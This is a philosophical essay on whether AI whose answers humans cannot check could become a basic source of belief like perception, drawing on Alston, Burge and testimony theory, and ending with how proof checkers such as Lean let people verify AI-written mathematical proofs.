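# Could advanced AI become a basic source of belief?

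## Basic sources of belief and circular support

In epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, a basic source of belief is a way of forming beliefs whose reliability nobody can establish without relying on that same source. Sense perception is the standard example, and memory and reasoning are usually counted too. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what, if anything, entitles people to trust these sources. If AI systems come to give answers that human perception, memory and reasoning cannot check, the only way to find out whether those answers are right would be to ask an AI. Accepting what an AI says might then be in the same position as perception. Whether that could happen, and whether trusting such a system would be as reasonable as trusting one's eyes, depends on exactly what position perception is in.

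In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston took up a question from Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, about whether people are rational to trust their basic sources of belief as they do. Alston defines a source of belief as a regular way of forming beliefs from a certain kind of input. For example, it looks to you as if there is a tree in front of you, and you come to believe that there is one. The input can also be other beliefs, as when someone draws a conclusion from things they already accept. We can choose how finely to divide the sources, treating perception as a single source or picking out something as narrow as recognising typewriters by sight.

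A source is reliable if it tends to yield mostly true beliefs in the situations in which people normally use it. Reliability is a tendency, so it differs from a good record. A source that nobody has ever used could still be reliable, and an unreliable source could build a good record through lucky guesses. Because the definition covers only normal situations, perception can be reliable even though it would mislead everyone in a world run by a deceiving demon. A good record under normal conditions is still strong evidence of reliability, and compiling one is the obvious way to test a source.

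### The goldfinch at the window

Alston illustrates such a test with a belief about a goldfinch. You look out of the kitchen window and form the belief that there is a goldfinch just outside. If someone wants to know whether you are right, the natural way to check is to go to the window and look, but that second look also uses perception. A friend sent to check would have to use perception too.

A camera seems more promising because it could have recorded the scene continuously, but somebody has to look at the pictures. If a machine analyzes the pictures, somebody has to look at the machine's display. A person has to see or hear the result at some point, however many instruments are involved.

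Alston then imagines a science of ecology as exact as the Newtonian mechanics that allowed astronomers to locate Neptune before anyone had seen it. With such a science, one might deduce that a goldfinch must have been at the window at that moment. The deduction would still depend on perception, because ecologists needed observations to arrive at their laws and somebody had to observe the particular facts about the surroundings to which those laws are applied.

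Arguments for the reliability of perception that don't check individual beliefs are also circular. Perception helps people predict and control events, and independent observers mostly agree, which would be odd if perception were wildly wrong. But people rely on perception to find out that a prediction came true or that other observers agree. Another argument is that without reliable perception there could be no shared language, and without language nobody could ask whether perception is reliable. This seems to need no observation, but Alston replies that without observation we can't rule out that humans are born with a common language. We know that they learn it from one another because we have observed them.

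Alston draws his definition from these cases. A source is basic if any otherwise good argument for its reliability will use premises drawn from that source. An independent vindication of a source is a good argument for its reliability that takes nothing from the source itself, so a basic source has none. A kitchen thermometer is not basic, because a cook can put it in boiling water and compare the reading with water's known boiling point. The cook has to trust eyesight to do this, but not the thermometer. Alston thinks that perception, memory, introspection (awareness of one's own mental states) and deductive and inductive reasoning are all plausibly basic, but he says outright that he has not established that there are any basic sources. For all he has shown, some argument from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted in the *Meditations*, might succeed.

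The definition concerns which arguments are available. It does not require a basic source to be reliable or its beliefs to be justified. Taken literally, it even covers a source that no otherwise good argument supports, because there is then no argument that avoids relying on the source. If an AI became basic in this sense, that alone would not be a reason to believe it.

### Where the circle lies

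Alston sets out the record of successes as an argument:

1. At one time, a person formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch at the window, and there was a goldfinch at the window.
2. At another time, a person formed the perceptual belief that there was a tree ahead, and there was a tree ahead.
3. And so on through a large, carefully chosen sample, in which, say, 97 percent of the beliefs are true.
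4. Therefore, perception is a reliable source of belief.

The crudest kind of circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, as in "perception is reliable, therefore perception is reliable." Alston calls this logical circularity, and an argument with this flaw can't establish anything. The track-record argument is not logically circular, because each premise concerns one belief and one state of affairs, and the general claim about perception appears only in the conclusion.

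The problem is that the second half of each entry ("and there was a goldfinch") itself comes from perception. If a challenger kept asking why you accept those entries, you would eventually have to answer that perception is reliable, and someone who sincerely denied that would have no reason to accept the entries. Alston calls this fault epistemic circularity, meaning that people can accept the premises of an argument for a source's reliability only by relying on that source. The reliance need not be conscious. Someone who forms perceptual beliefs without hesitation acts as if perception were reliable, even if they have never considered whether it is.

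Epistemic circularity depends on who is arguing. Beings who could learn about goldfinches without using their senses could argue from the same premises to the same conclusion without circularity. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, therefore define it as a fault an argument has for a particular thinker, given how that thinker came to be justified in believing the premises.

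### What a circular argument can still do

Reid thought that using a faculty to prove its own reliability was ridiculous. He compared it to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. More surprisingly, Alston concluded that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion.

His reasoning depends on what it takes to be justified in an ordinary perceptual belief. Suppose a belief is justified if things appear to your senses to be that way, you hold the belief on that basis, and you have no overriding reason to the contrary. This principle does not require you to have any view about the reliability of perception, so you can be justified in believing each entry in the record before you are justified in believing anything about perception in general. The entries then support the general claim that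 perception is reliable by ordinary induction, and your belief in that claim gains a justification it did not have before. You relied on perception in practice throughout, but you did not need to be justified in assuming its reliability.

A critic of the principle might object that nobody is justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable. Alston replies that this demand has no natural stopping point. If the right experience is not enough without a justified belief that such experiences are reliable, then why would the experience plus that belief be enough without a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on? At some point, a condition must be enough for justification without a further belief that it is reliable, and Alston asks why the experience itself could not be enough. This is a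 good reply to the demand that every source meet this requirement, but it does not establish which sources are exempt.

Alston also grants that the argument cannot persuade somewho does not rely on perception even in practice, because that person has no reason to accept the entries. It can only lead people who already rely on perception to believe explicitly that it is reliable. In 1986 he thought it could also reassure someone who goes on trusting the senses while wondering whether that is rational. Lynch and Silva quote him later conceding that the argument is "not going to help anyone who is unsure about the matter". He also observed that a crystal-ball gazer could make the same kind of case. Few people are really unsure about perception, but many are unsure about a new source, and the circular argument is of little use to them.

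Some philosophers think that the fault goes deeper than a failure to persuade. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a driver called Roxanne has a very reliable petrol gauge but does not know that it is reliable. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes the reading and believes that the tank is that full. After many readings she has a perfect record of agreement between gauge and tank, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable without ever having checked the tank. Vogel calls it bootstrapping when someone uses a source's own outputs as evidence that the source is reliable. Roxanne seems to have learned nothing about the gauge, and the problem cannot be that she fails to persuade a doubter, because nobody in the story doubts the gauge. Her procedure may look so bad partly because she could have measured the fuel directly. Nobody can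 do the same for perception as a whole, but it is hard to see how the lack of a better test would make a worthless one good.

Everyone in this debate accepts that a belief can have defeaters, which are reasons that remove or weaken the justification it would otherwise have. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch on the sill because you seem to see one. Learning that a neighbour has put a painted wooden goldfinch there would count against the belief itself. Learning that you have been given a drug that causes hallucinations would instead give you reason to doubt that what you seem to see is there. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, grants that further information could always defeat perceptual justification. Circular support cannot restore justification lost in this way. If you have good reason to think that your colour vision is faulty, looking at more colours will not justify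 trusting it again, because each new look is equally suspect. Alston's result is therefore strongest where nobody has a particular reason for doubt.

A stricter standard would require an inquirer to show that every premise is justified, then that every premise used in showing this is justified, and so on. No source meets this standard. Alston argues that the attempt soon becomes logically circular for any source, provided that calling a kind of belief justified includes calling its source reliable. He concludes that nobody can justify everything explicitly at once, but not that knowledge is impossible. Rejecting AI for failing this standard would be unfair, since perception fails it too.

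### Three meanings of "basic"

Alston's definition gives one meaning of "basic", which we can call *basic in the circularity sense*. Philosophers also use the word in two other ways, and an argument that switches between these meanings can seem to prove far more than it does.

A source is *basic in the default sense* if, absent reasons for doubt, beliefs from it are justified without prior evidence that the source is reliable. The principle above about perceptual belief gives perception this status. The philosopher Stewart Cohen has a parallel notion for knowledge. He calls knowledge "basic" if a person can get it from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* counts Alston and Pryor among the many philosophers who allow for such knowledge.

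A method is *basic in use* for a thinker who relies on it directly and not because some other method supports it. In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, Enoch and Schechter use this notion to describe how a particular person reasons. Most adults use perception and memory as basic methods, but someone who trusts a favourite thermometer because of good evidence that it works is not using it as basic.

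A source can be basic in one of these senses without being basic in the other. Imagine people who read the fate of the dead in tea leaves. Nobody has any other access to the subject, so any case for the leaves has to draw on the leaves, which makes the practice basic in the circularity sense. Yet hardly anyone would say that the resulting beliefs are justified by default. Smell, taken by itself, is basic only in the default sense. If the milk smells sour, you are justified in believing that it is off without first checking that your nose is reliable, though you could test your nose by tasting the milk or looking for curds. Wishful thinking is Enoch and Schechter's example of a method that somebody could use as basic without being justified. It is not basic in the circularity sense either, because one can compare what people hoped for with what happened. On their view, perception differs from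 wishful thinking because it is indispensable to projects that reason requires of us.

Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, resists part of this separation. He argues that a source which justifies beliefs without help from another source must also be basic in Alston's sense. If you vouch for one such source by means of a second, you can then question the second. You can't go back to the first, because you had already questioned it, so you need a third, and then a fourth. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, Sosna concludes that the support has to become circular. This is a strong reason to think that people cannot vouch for *all* their sources from outside, but it doesn't show that they cannot vouch for a particular one. Testing smell by taste and sight still works for anyone who is not doubting all the senses together. Alston makes the related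 point that a full argument for perception has to cover every sense, which makes the argument circular again.

Testimony, the acceptance of what others say, is the most instructive case for AI because an AI's answer also reaches people as a statement. Alston includes testimony when he reports Reid's basic sources, along with perception, introspection, memory and reasoning, but omits it without comment from his own list of plausible basic sources a few pages later. Testimony's status is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), the dominant problem in the field is whether one can justify testimony's reliability by appeal to sources such as perception, memory and inference. Some testimony is easy to check, as when a stranger tells you where the station is and you walk there, but checking the date of a medieval battle mostly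 means relying on more testimony.

A separate dispute concerns the default sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that reductionists treat believing what one hears as similar to inference and put a relatively heavy burden on the hearer, while anti-reductionists treat it as more like perception or memory. An anti-reductionist can still think that people are able to check testimony from outside, and a philosopher who finds that some body of testimony cannot be checked that way can still conclude that hearers should not believe it.

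## The argument that uncheckable AI would become basic

People may be unable to check some of the answers that AI systems give. Suppose historians ask an AI system why an ancient people who left no writing abandoned their city, and it answers that a crop disease drove them out. The site now lies under a reservoir, so nobody can dig for more evidence, and the answer draws on more excavation records than any person could read. The historians can ask another AI system, but they have no other way to test the answer. An output is uncheckable in this sense if humans cannot test whether it is true, directly or through its consequences, without relying on AI.

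From such cases one can argue that AI would come to be in the same position as perception:

1. In some domain, a class of AI systems gives uncheckable outputs.
2. Any good argument that these systems are reliable in that domain must therefore use their own outputs as premises.
3. So the class is basic there in the circularity sense.
4. If a source is basic in the circularity sense and shares perception's relevant features, then beliefs from it are justified by default.
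5. The class of AI systems shares those features.
6. So trust in these systems has the same standing as trust in perception.

Steps 1 to 3 show at most that the AI has no independent vindication, which is not enough to make it a basic source of belief. Perception also lacks independent vindication, but so does reading the fate of the dead in tea leaves.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 alone. If a spacecraft will never return, nobody can check its thermometer against a second instrument. Engineers still have good reason to trust the thermometer, because they tested it before launch and know how it responds to heat. An AI system might likewise have a good record on questions people can check, or engineers might come to understand how it reaches its answers. Step 2 holds only if every argument of this kind for trusting the AI fails.

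Steps 4 and 5 have to supply the reason for trust, because the circularity contributes less to it than one might expect. Smell has default standing even though it isn't basic in the circularity sense. Tea leaves are basic in that sense but don't deserve trust. If perception's relevant features justify trust, they would do so with or without the circularity. A defender of AI can use the circularity to answer critics who demand outside proof that the AI is reliable, since perception can't meet that demand either. That reply is fair, but it gives no positive reason to believe the AI.

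Philosophers disagree about which features of perception are relevant. For Enoch and Schechter, the relevant feature is that we need perception to succeed at projects that are rationally required of us. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* summarises a different account, by the American philosopher Tyler Burge. He holds that people are entitled to a perceptual belief if it comes from a natural perceptual ability that is working properly, if beliefs of that type are reliable in the kind of environment that shaped the ability, and if the belief takes its content from perceptual states that are themselves reliably accurate. The perceiver need not know that these conditions are met, or even understand them. An AI system could be as reliable as eyesight without being a natural ability of its user, so someone who defends step 4 with Burge's conditions can't defend step 5 by appealing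 to reliability alone.

Even if all the steps are sound, step 6 may show only that trust in AI is the same kind of trust as trust in perception, not that an AI's answer deserves as much confidence as a clear view of one's own hand. A glimpse through fog and a long look in daylight both justify beliefs by default, but the long look justifies them more strongly.

### Which AI systems count as one source

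A "class of AI systems" could be a single model, a company's family of models, all large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text), or any of these restricted to one subject. Alston lets us divide sources as finely as we like, and how we divide AI systems can change whether they count as a basic source.

Suppose three companies each have a language model, and the historians ask all three models a thousand questions like the one about the city. Model X is right 95 percent of the time, model Y 85 percent and model Z 60 percent, but no human can find this out. If the source is model X, the historians can use Y's answers to build a track record for it. Each entry has the form "X answered that disease emptied the city, and disease did empty the city", with the second half taken from Y. The record doesn't depend on trusting X, so X is not basic in the circularity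 sense. If the source is "large language models", the second half of each entry comes from the source itself, so the class is basic, even though the historians and their evidence are the same.

The historians gain little by calling X non-basic, since they still need a reason to trust Y. They could use Z to support Y, but they would then have no model left to support Z. This suggests that, when assessing circularity, it is sensible to group together all systems whose only support comes from one another, which here means all three models.

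However, the wide class is a poor choice for judging reliability. If the historians use the three models equally often, the class is right 80 percent of the time, which is misleading for someone who only consults X. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) makes a similar point about track records when discussing how scientists can justify relying on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable model have failed, but those failures should count neither for nor against a particular model that works. Scientists find out how accurate a model is by testing that model.

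The argument needs a single class that is reliable in the way that perception is and whose reliability nothing outside it can confirm. Widening the class makes the first claim harder to defend and the second easier, and narrowing it does the opposite. This would be less of a problem if all the models were so alike that they were right and wrong about the same things. But then a mistake in one would probably be a mistake in all of them, and the historians would learn very little from the models' agreement.

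The argument must also define the domain's boundary. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) defends the view that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, produces scientific knowledge even though its predictions have not been tested empirically and don't reveal the principles behind its success. Here the class is a single model in a single field. If the field is protein structure in general, AlphaFold is not basic, because laboratories can determine the structures of many proteins by experiment. But if the field includes only proteins that no laboratory can examine, AlphaFold's predictions cannot be checked directly.

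If a source counts as basic wherever nobody can check it, sources become basic too easily. A kitchen thermometer would be basic for last Tuesday's readings, which nobody can now compare with anything. Yet its performance on other days is good evidence about Tuesday, because nothing about Tuesday made it work differently. An uncheckable domain is interesting only if the AI might perform differently there than it does where people can check it.

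### Answers that people have to read or hear

One might object that AI cannot be a basic source of belief because learning from it depends on perception. Nobody can learn from an AI without seeing words on a screen, hearing a voice or using some other sense.

Under Alston's definition, a basic source can depend on other sources, because an argument for its reliability can be circular even if only some of the premises come from that source. Alston considers memory and reasoning plausible basic sources, even though much of what people remember is what they once saw or heard, and reasoning needs premises from somewhere. The historians would need their eyesight to read their AI's answers, but an argument for the AI's reliability would still be circular if it had to assume that some of those answers were true.

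The same issue comes up with human testimony. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that Burge separates two entitlements. One allows a hearer to assume that they have understood what someone asserted, and the other allows them to believe it. If Alice says that Bob is on his way to the party, her friend needs the first to believe that Alice said so and the second to believe that Bob is coming. Someone who reads an AI's answer also has to take both steps. Perfect eyesight would assure the historians that the screen shows the words "crop disease", but not that crop disease emptied the city.

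In 1993, Burge argued that a hearer's justification sometimes doesn't depend on perception at all. He had noticed that hearers could sometimes remain justified even when perception had failed to identify the utterance properly. By 2011 he had changed his mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that justification survived in those cases only because people massively presume that perception is reliable. He now holds that what people learn from others always rests partly on perception, but he still thinks hearers don't have to infer that a speaker is trustworthy.

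If this is right for human speech, it is also right for AI, and it limits how far AI can be compared to perception. A belief that comes from an AI carries the risk of misreading as well as the risk that the AI is wrong. If someone reads figures correctly 99 percent of the time and the AI's figures are right 95 percent of the time, the person ends up with the right figure about 94 percent of the time, assuming the two errors are unrelated. People could also stop trusting AI and go on trusting their eyes, but if they stopped trusting their senses, they would have no way to learn what an AI had answered.

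Language models also depend on perception in a less direct way. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, points out that much of what people tell one another comes from their senses, so testimony can't be reliable unless perception is. The same is true of the texts language models learn from. For example, the answer about the city draws on excavation records, which exist because archaeologists looked at what they had dug up.

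### When an AI contradicts perception

A source can correct perception in a particular case even though we receive the correction through our senses. If your neighbour tells you that the goldfinch on your windowsill is a wooden one, you need your ears to hear this, but it is still reasonable to doubt what you saw. Similarly, we needn't always trust perception over an AI when the two conflict.

Suppose a doctor sees nothing wrong on a scan and an AI system reports a tumour. The doctor needs their eyes to read the report, but that alone is no reason to trust their eyes over the AI. Which to believe depends on which has the better record with scans of this kind. A biopsy may settle the question, but if it can, the AI's report is checkable and the AI isn't basic in this domain.

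If an AI's answer contradicts what people can see, they can look again, measure, or ask others to look, so the answer was checkable all along. The answer about the abandoned city, by contrast, conflicts with nothing the historians can observe. An AI that was basic in some domain would seldom contradict perception in that domain. People who trust the AI would therefore face fewer such conflicts, but they would also lose the ordinary way of finding out that it is wrong.

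Conflict could still arise if an AI reported that human perception is mistaken in a way that no measurement would reveal. A limited report of this kind might be believable. Vision scientists have persuaded people that two lines that look unequal are equal, though they did it with a ruler that everyone could read. But anyone who believed a report that the senses are unreliable in general would lose their reason to think they had read it correctly. Readers have less reason to accept an AI's report the more of their perception they would have to doubt.

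### A new source of belief, or an old one

People already learn from other people and from instruments. If AI belongs to one of these kinds of source, it isn't a new source and may have the same standing as others of its kind. It might inherit whatever default trust people owe to speakers if it counts as a speaker, but would probably inherit none if it counts as an instrument. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) describes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that people may trust their senses by default but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. They get it by using the instrument repeatedly and finding that it gives correct results. Nobody can do this with uncheckable outputs, so if AI is an instrument and Sosa is right, the argument fails at step 5.

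Burge's account of testimony is the most promising one for a defender of AI because it doesn't require the speaker to be human. It rests on his Acceptance Principle, under which people are entitled to accept what is intelligible to them and presented as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. As Graham reconstructs Burge's argument for the principle, intelligible statements are a sign of a rational source, and rationality is a sign of truth because rational beings have reliable ways of forming beliefs. Intelligible statements are therefore a sign of truth. The sign can mislead, but a hearer may rely on it unless there are reasons for doubt. By Graham's account, the source could just as well be a Martian or "an intelligent blob".

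Rational beings also lie when it suits them, which seems to break the link between rationality and truth. Burge replies that one of reason's functions is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may act rationally from a selfish point of view but fails to fulfil this function. A hearer may presume that a speaker is fulfilling it unless something suggests otherwise. Graham objects that having a function does not guarantee fulfilling it reliably. A rabbit's danger-detection system may raise false alarms more often than not and still keep enough rabbits alive to do its job. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, and suspects that it may depend on facts about human social life. If it does, nobody can assume that the principle extends to AI.

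Burge (1997), in *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, says that the entitlement does not extend to every device that conveys information. We can read the time from a clock, for example, but we are not entitled to treat its output as an assertion or any other expression of reason. Trusting a clock therefore requires another kind of support.

A language model resembles the clock in some ways and the Martian in others. Unlike the clock, it can produce sentences that nobody has written before and give reasons for them. But a stranger's intelligible speech is a sign of rationality because it is hard to see what else could explain it, whereas a language model's sentences can be explained by its having learned from text that rational people wrote. Its sentences would then be a sign of those people's rationality, whether or not the model has any of its own. That might be a reason to believe the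 model when it repeats what many people know, but it is a much weaker reason to believe what it says about the abandoned city, because none of those people knew why the inhabitants had left.

On Graham's reading, hearers whose understanding is working normally keep Burge's entitlement even if the speakers around them have become unreliable, provided that they have no reason to suspect this. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a human correspondent might therefore be entitled to believe it, while someone who knows that it is a chatbot has a possible reason for doubt. In either case the entitlement could persist while most of the chatbot's answers were false, so it would give little assurance that an uncheckable answer was true.

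Other philosophers think that a machine cannot testify at all. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) build on Robert Brandom's theory that a person who asserts something becomes responsible for defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that this is a reason to leave, hasn't really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs, so it makes no assertions. In their view, its output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap, by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

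Sparrow and Flenady compare AI to a parrot in one of Brandom's examples, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener who knows this can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not described anything, and the listener is responsible for the inference. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this difference between a signal and a description because someone has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it.

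A person who vouches for a machine doesn't need to fully understand how it works. Sparrow and Flenady allow that it may be enough if someone with a record of sound judgment has observed over time that the machine is reliable. But the person usually needs some way to tell whether its outputs match the facts. Nobody can do this for uncheckable outputs, so vouching is hardest where AI would be a basic source of belief. Even in easier cases, they say, a community can cover the gap but never close it, because it may later find that relying on the machine was irresponsible.

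This is a serious objection to treating AI as a speaker, but it is weaker against the comparison with perception. Nobody can hold an eye responsible either. A person who believes what they see takes responsibility for the belief, and perhaps a person who believes an AI could do the same. Sparrow and Flenady would answer that an AI's outputs have no conceptual content of their own, so there is nothing to believe until a human being has made the claim. But their account of the parrot allows someone to learn that a thing is red from a creature that asserts nothing. The listener needs evidence that the squawk and the colour go together, and there is no equivalent evidence for an uncheckable AI.

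Freiman treats conversational AI as neither a speaker nor an instrument, and proposes a third category, technology-based beliefs. In his view, theories of testimony assume a human speaker, while theories of instruments concern signs, not sentences. A philosopher analysing the green light on a phone charger would ask about the light, the eye and the causal connection between the light and the battery, but not about a statement that the battery is full. Conversational AI therefore needs a category for sources that aren't human but produce statements people can assess. This category reasonably describes what is unusual about AI, but it doesn't establish when anyone should believe what an AI says. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that the category is only a rough sketch that doesn't specify when such beliefs are justified or amount to knowledge.

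Iizuka prefers to classify beliefs by what the user does. Someone who takes an AI's answer at face value treats it as a speaker, and someone who interprets the answer as evidence of something else treats it as an instrument. A user may also accept some answers and ignore others, and Iizuka gives a simple model of how much this helps. Let *a* be the proportion of the AI's outputs that are true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges an output correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The proportion of accepted outputs that are true is then

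*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the AI is right 60 percent of the time and the user judges correctly 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the beliefs the user forms are true. A mediocre source can therefore be useful to a discerning person. But if the user can do no better than guess, *b* is 0.5 and the formula gives *a*, so only 60 percent of the beliefs are true. Users facing uncheckable outputs may be in this position, with beliefs only as reliable as the AI. They might still notice signs such as hesitant wording, but they couldn't establish without AI that those signs were related to truth.

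Duede assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, and asks whether this justification is of a familiar kind. He concludes that it can't be explained by induction from past success, trust in instruments or trust in experts.

Duede gives several reasons why past success isn't enough to justify relying on a model. It seems the most natural basis, since developers routinely test models on data not used in training. But training often yields many models that do equally well on the test and then behave very differently in use. Rare events may also occur more often in the world than in the test. In some domains, extreme cases are individually unusual but fairly common taken together, and a test can include many of them and still miss the one that matters. Scientists could look for such weaknesses if they understood how a model works. They can inspect every number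 inside it, but they generally can't interpret those numbers in terms of the model's subject.

Scientists' trust in instruments rests on more than a record of correct readings. A mercury thermometer works because of a regular physical process, and a computer simulation carries out a procedure that comes from a theory. Duede argues that scientists can't rely on the process inside a deep learning model in the same way. They may normally presume that a colleague in another field follows good practice and is honest, but Duede does not think they can presume this of a model. He concludes that whatever justifies trust in deep learning must be philosophically new.

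If Duede is right, AI has a better claim than most technologies to be a new source of belief, but a new source need not be basic in the default sense. He asks what justifies scientists in believing that a model is reliable, but a source that is basic in the default sense doesn't require that belief. His conclusion is compatible with the view that people should trust an AI only after gathering evidence that it is reliable, perhaps evidence of a kind that philosophers have yet to describe.

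In a 2026 exchange, philosophers disagreed about comparing AI systems to experts. Laypeople often can't follow an expert's reasoning, and some philosophers infer that people may trust an opaque AI system in the same way. É. Boisseau disputes this in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Boisseau denies that a shared degree of opacity makes experts and AI systems alike "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority (roughly, something whose answers people have reason to defer to), not that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that an AI could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

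An AI might be an authority that deserves deference without having the understanding that people expect of an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that AI systems have the intellectual abilities that expertise requires, but argue that a person who uses an AI properly can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority. If an AI can be both an instrument and an expert, classifying it as one or the other won't settle whether people may trust it by default.

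The comparison with experts has another weakness when outputs cannot be checked. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still rely on other surgeons being able to. They trained the surgeon, they know the results of similar operations, and they would probably notice if the reasoning were bad. But the historians who asked about the abandoned city are themselves the experts on it, and they cannot judge the answer any better than anyone else.

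## Where human checks still reach AI outputs

People can test most AI outputs more easily than the answer about the abandoned city. Whether step 1 of the argument holds in a given domain depends on what tests people have and where each one stops working.

People can check an AI's work by redoing it themselves. They can also verify results that are easier to check than to find. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. They can compare a prediction with what happens. They can also look for inconsistencies between an AI's answers, which show that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer.

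### Redoing the work

One way to check an AI's output is to redo the work, which relies on human reasoning and memory, usually those of experts. OpenAI reports that when one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Reading a proof closely is a way of redoing it, because readers have to see for themselves that each step follows.

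Checking AI outputs takes a lot of expert time. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI describes running a model on ten research-level problems whose authors already had solutions. It estimates that a university department in the right fields could conceivably solve many of them in a week. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. At ten problems a week, a department would need most of a year to redo these, and unlike the first ten, they had not been solved before. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within four days of the release, and they consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

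Experts also make mistakes when they redo each other's work. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while translating one enormous theorem into computer code. All were minor and correctable, but referees had missed them. People cannot check AI outputs by redoing the work when an output is too long, when there are too many outputs, or when the reasoning is beyond them.

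### What a proof checker does

Mathematics is the clearest case in which people can check work they could not have done and may not be able to follow. They use formal proofs, which break an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use a program called Lean. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

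Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if it fits one of a fixed list of logical rules, such as the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together give "B". However complicated or unreliable the software that finds the proof is, the kernel rejects any bad step. Someone who accepts the proof has to trust the kernel and the basic axioms of mathematics, but not the AI.

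In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that no method using only a modest number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond the standard that journals normally demand. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's paper ran to 70 pages, with about 73,000 lines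 of Lean, and that no mathematician had checked it by hand when it came out. Lean had therefore checked the proof, without relying on AI, before any human had worked through it.

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, mentions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let a false proof through. The remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independent checkers accepted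 the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Sutherland (2026) notes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his checks with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The checkers themselves are ordinary programs that anyone can run without AI, and other people did run them. The evidence is therefore not limited to the tool's own report that the checks passed, which would make it circular.

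Alston would point out that the people who wrote and tested the checkers had to rely on reasoning and perception. People rely on both for every proof, including those they find and check by hand. But none of this requires anyone to assume that the AI is reliable.

### What the machine has proved

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement means what people think it means. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake in the statement's meaning triggers no error and leaves you with a theorem that is true but not the one intended.

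Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. A one-line version in Lean can look right but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the line as a statement, although no proof of it would pass. The opposite mistake, a statement that is accidentally too weak, is more dangerous because such a statement may be easy to prove.

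Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena discusses, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For instance, one paper settles an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in a result from October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved a 27-year-old conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's Lean code proves a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed version, so anyone who relied on that comparison alone would be trusting AI again.

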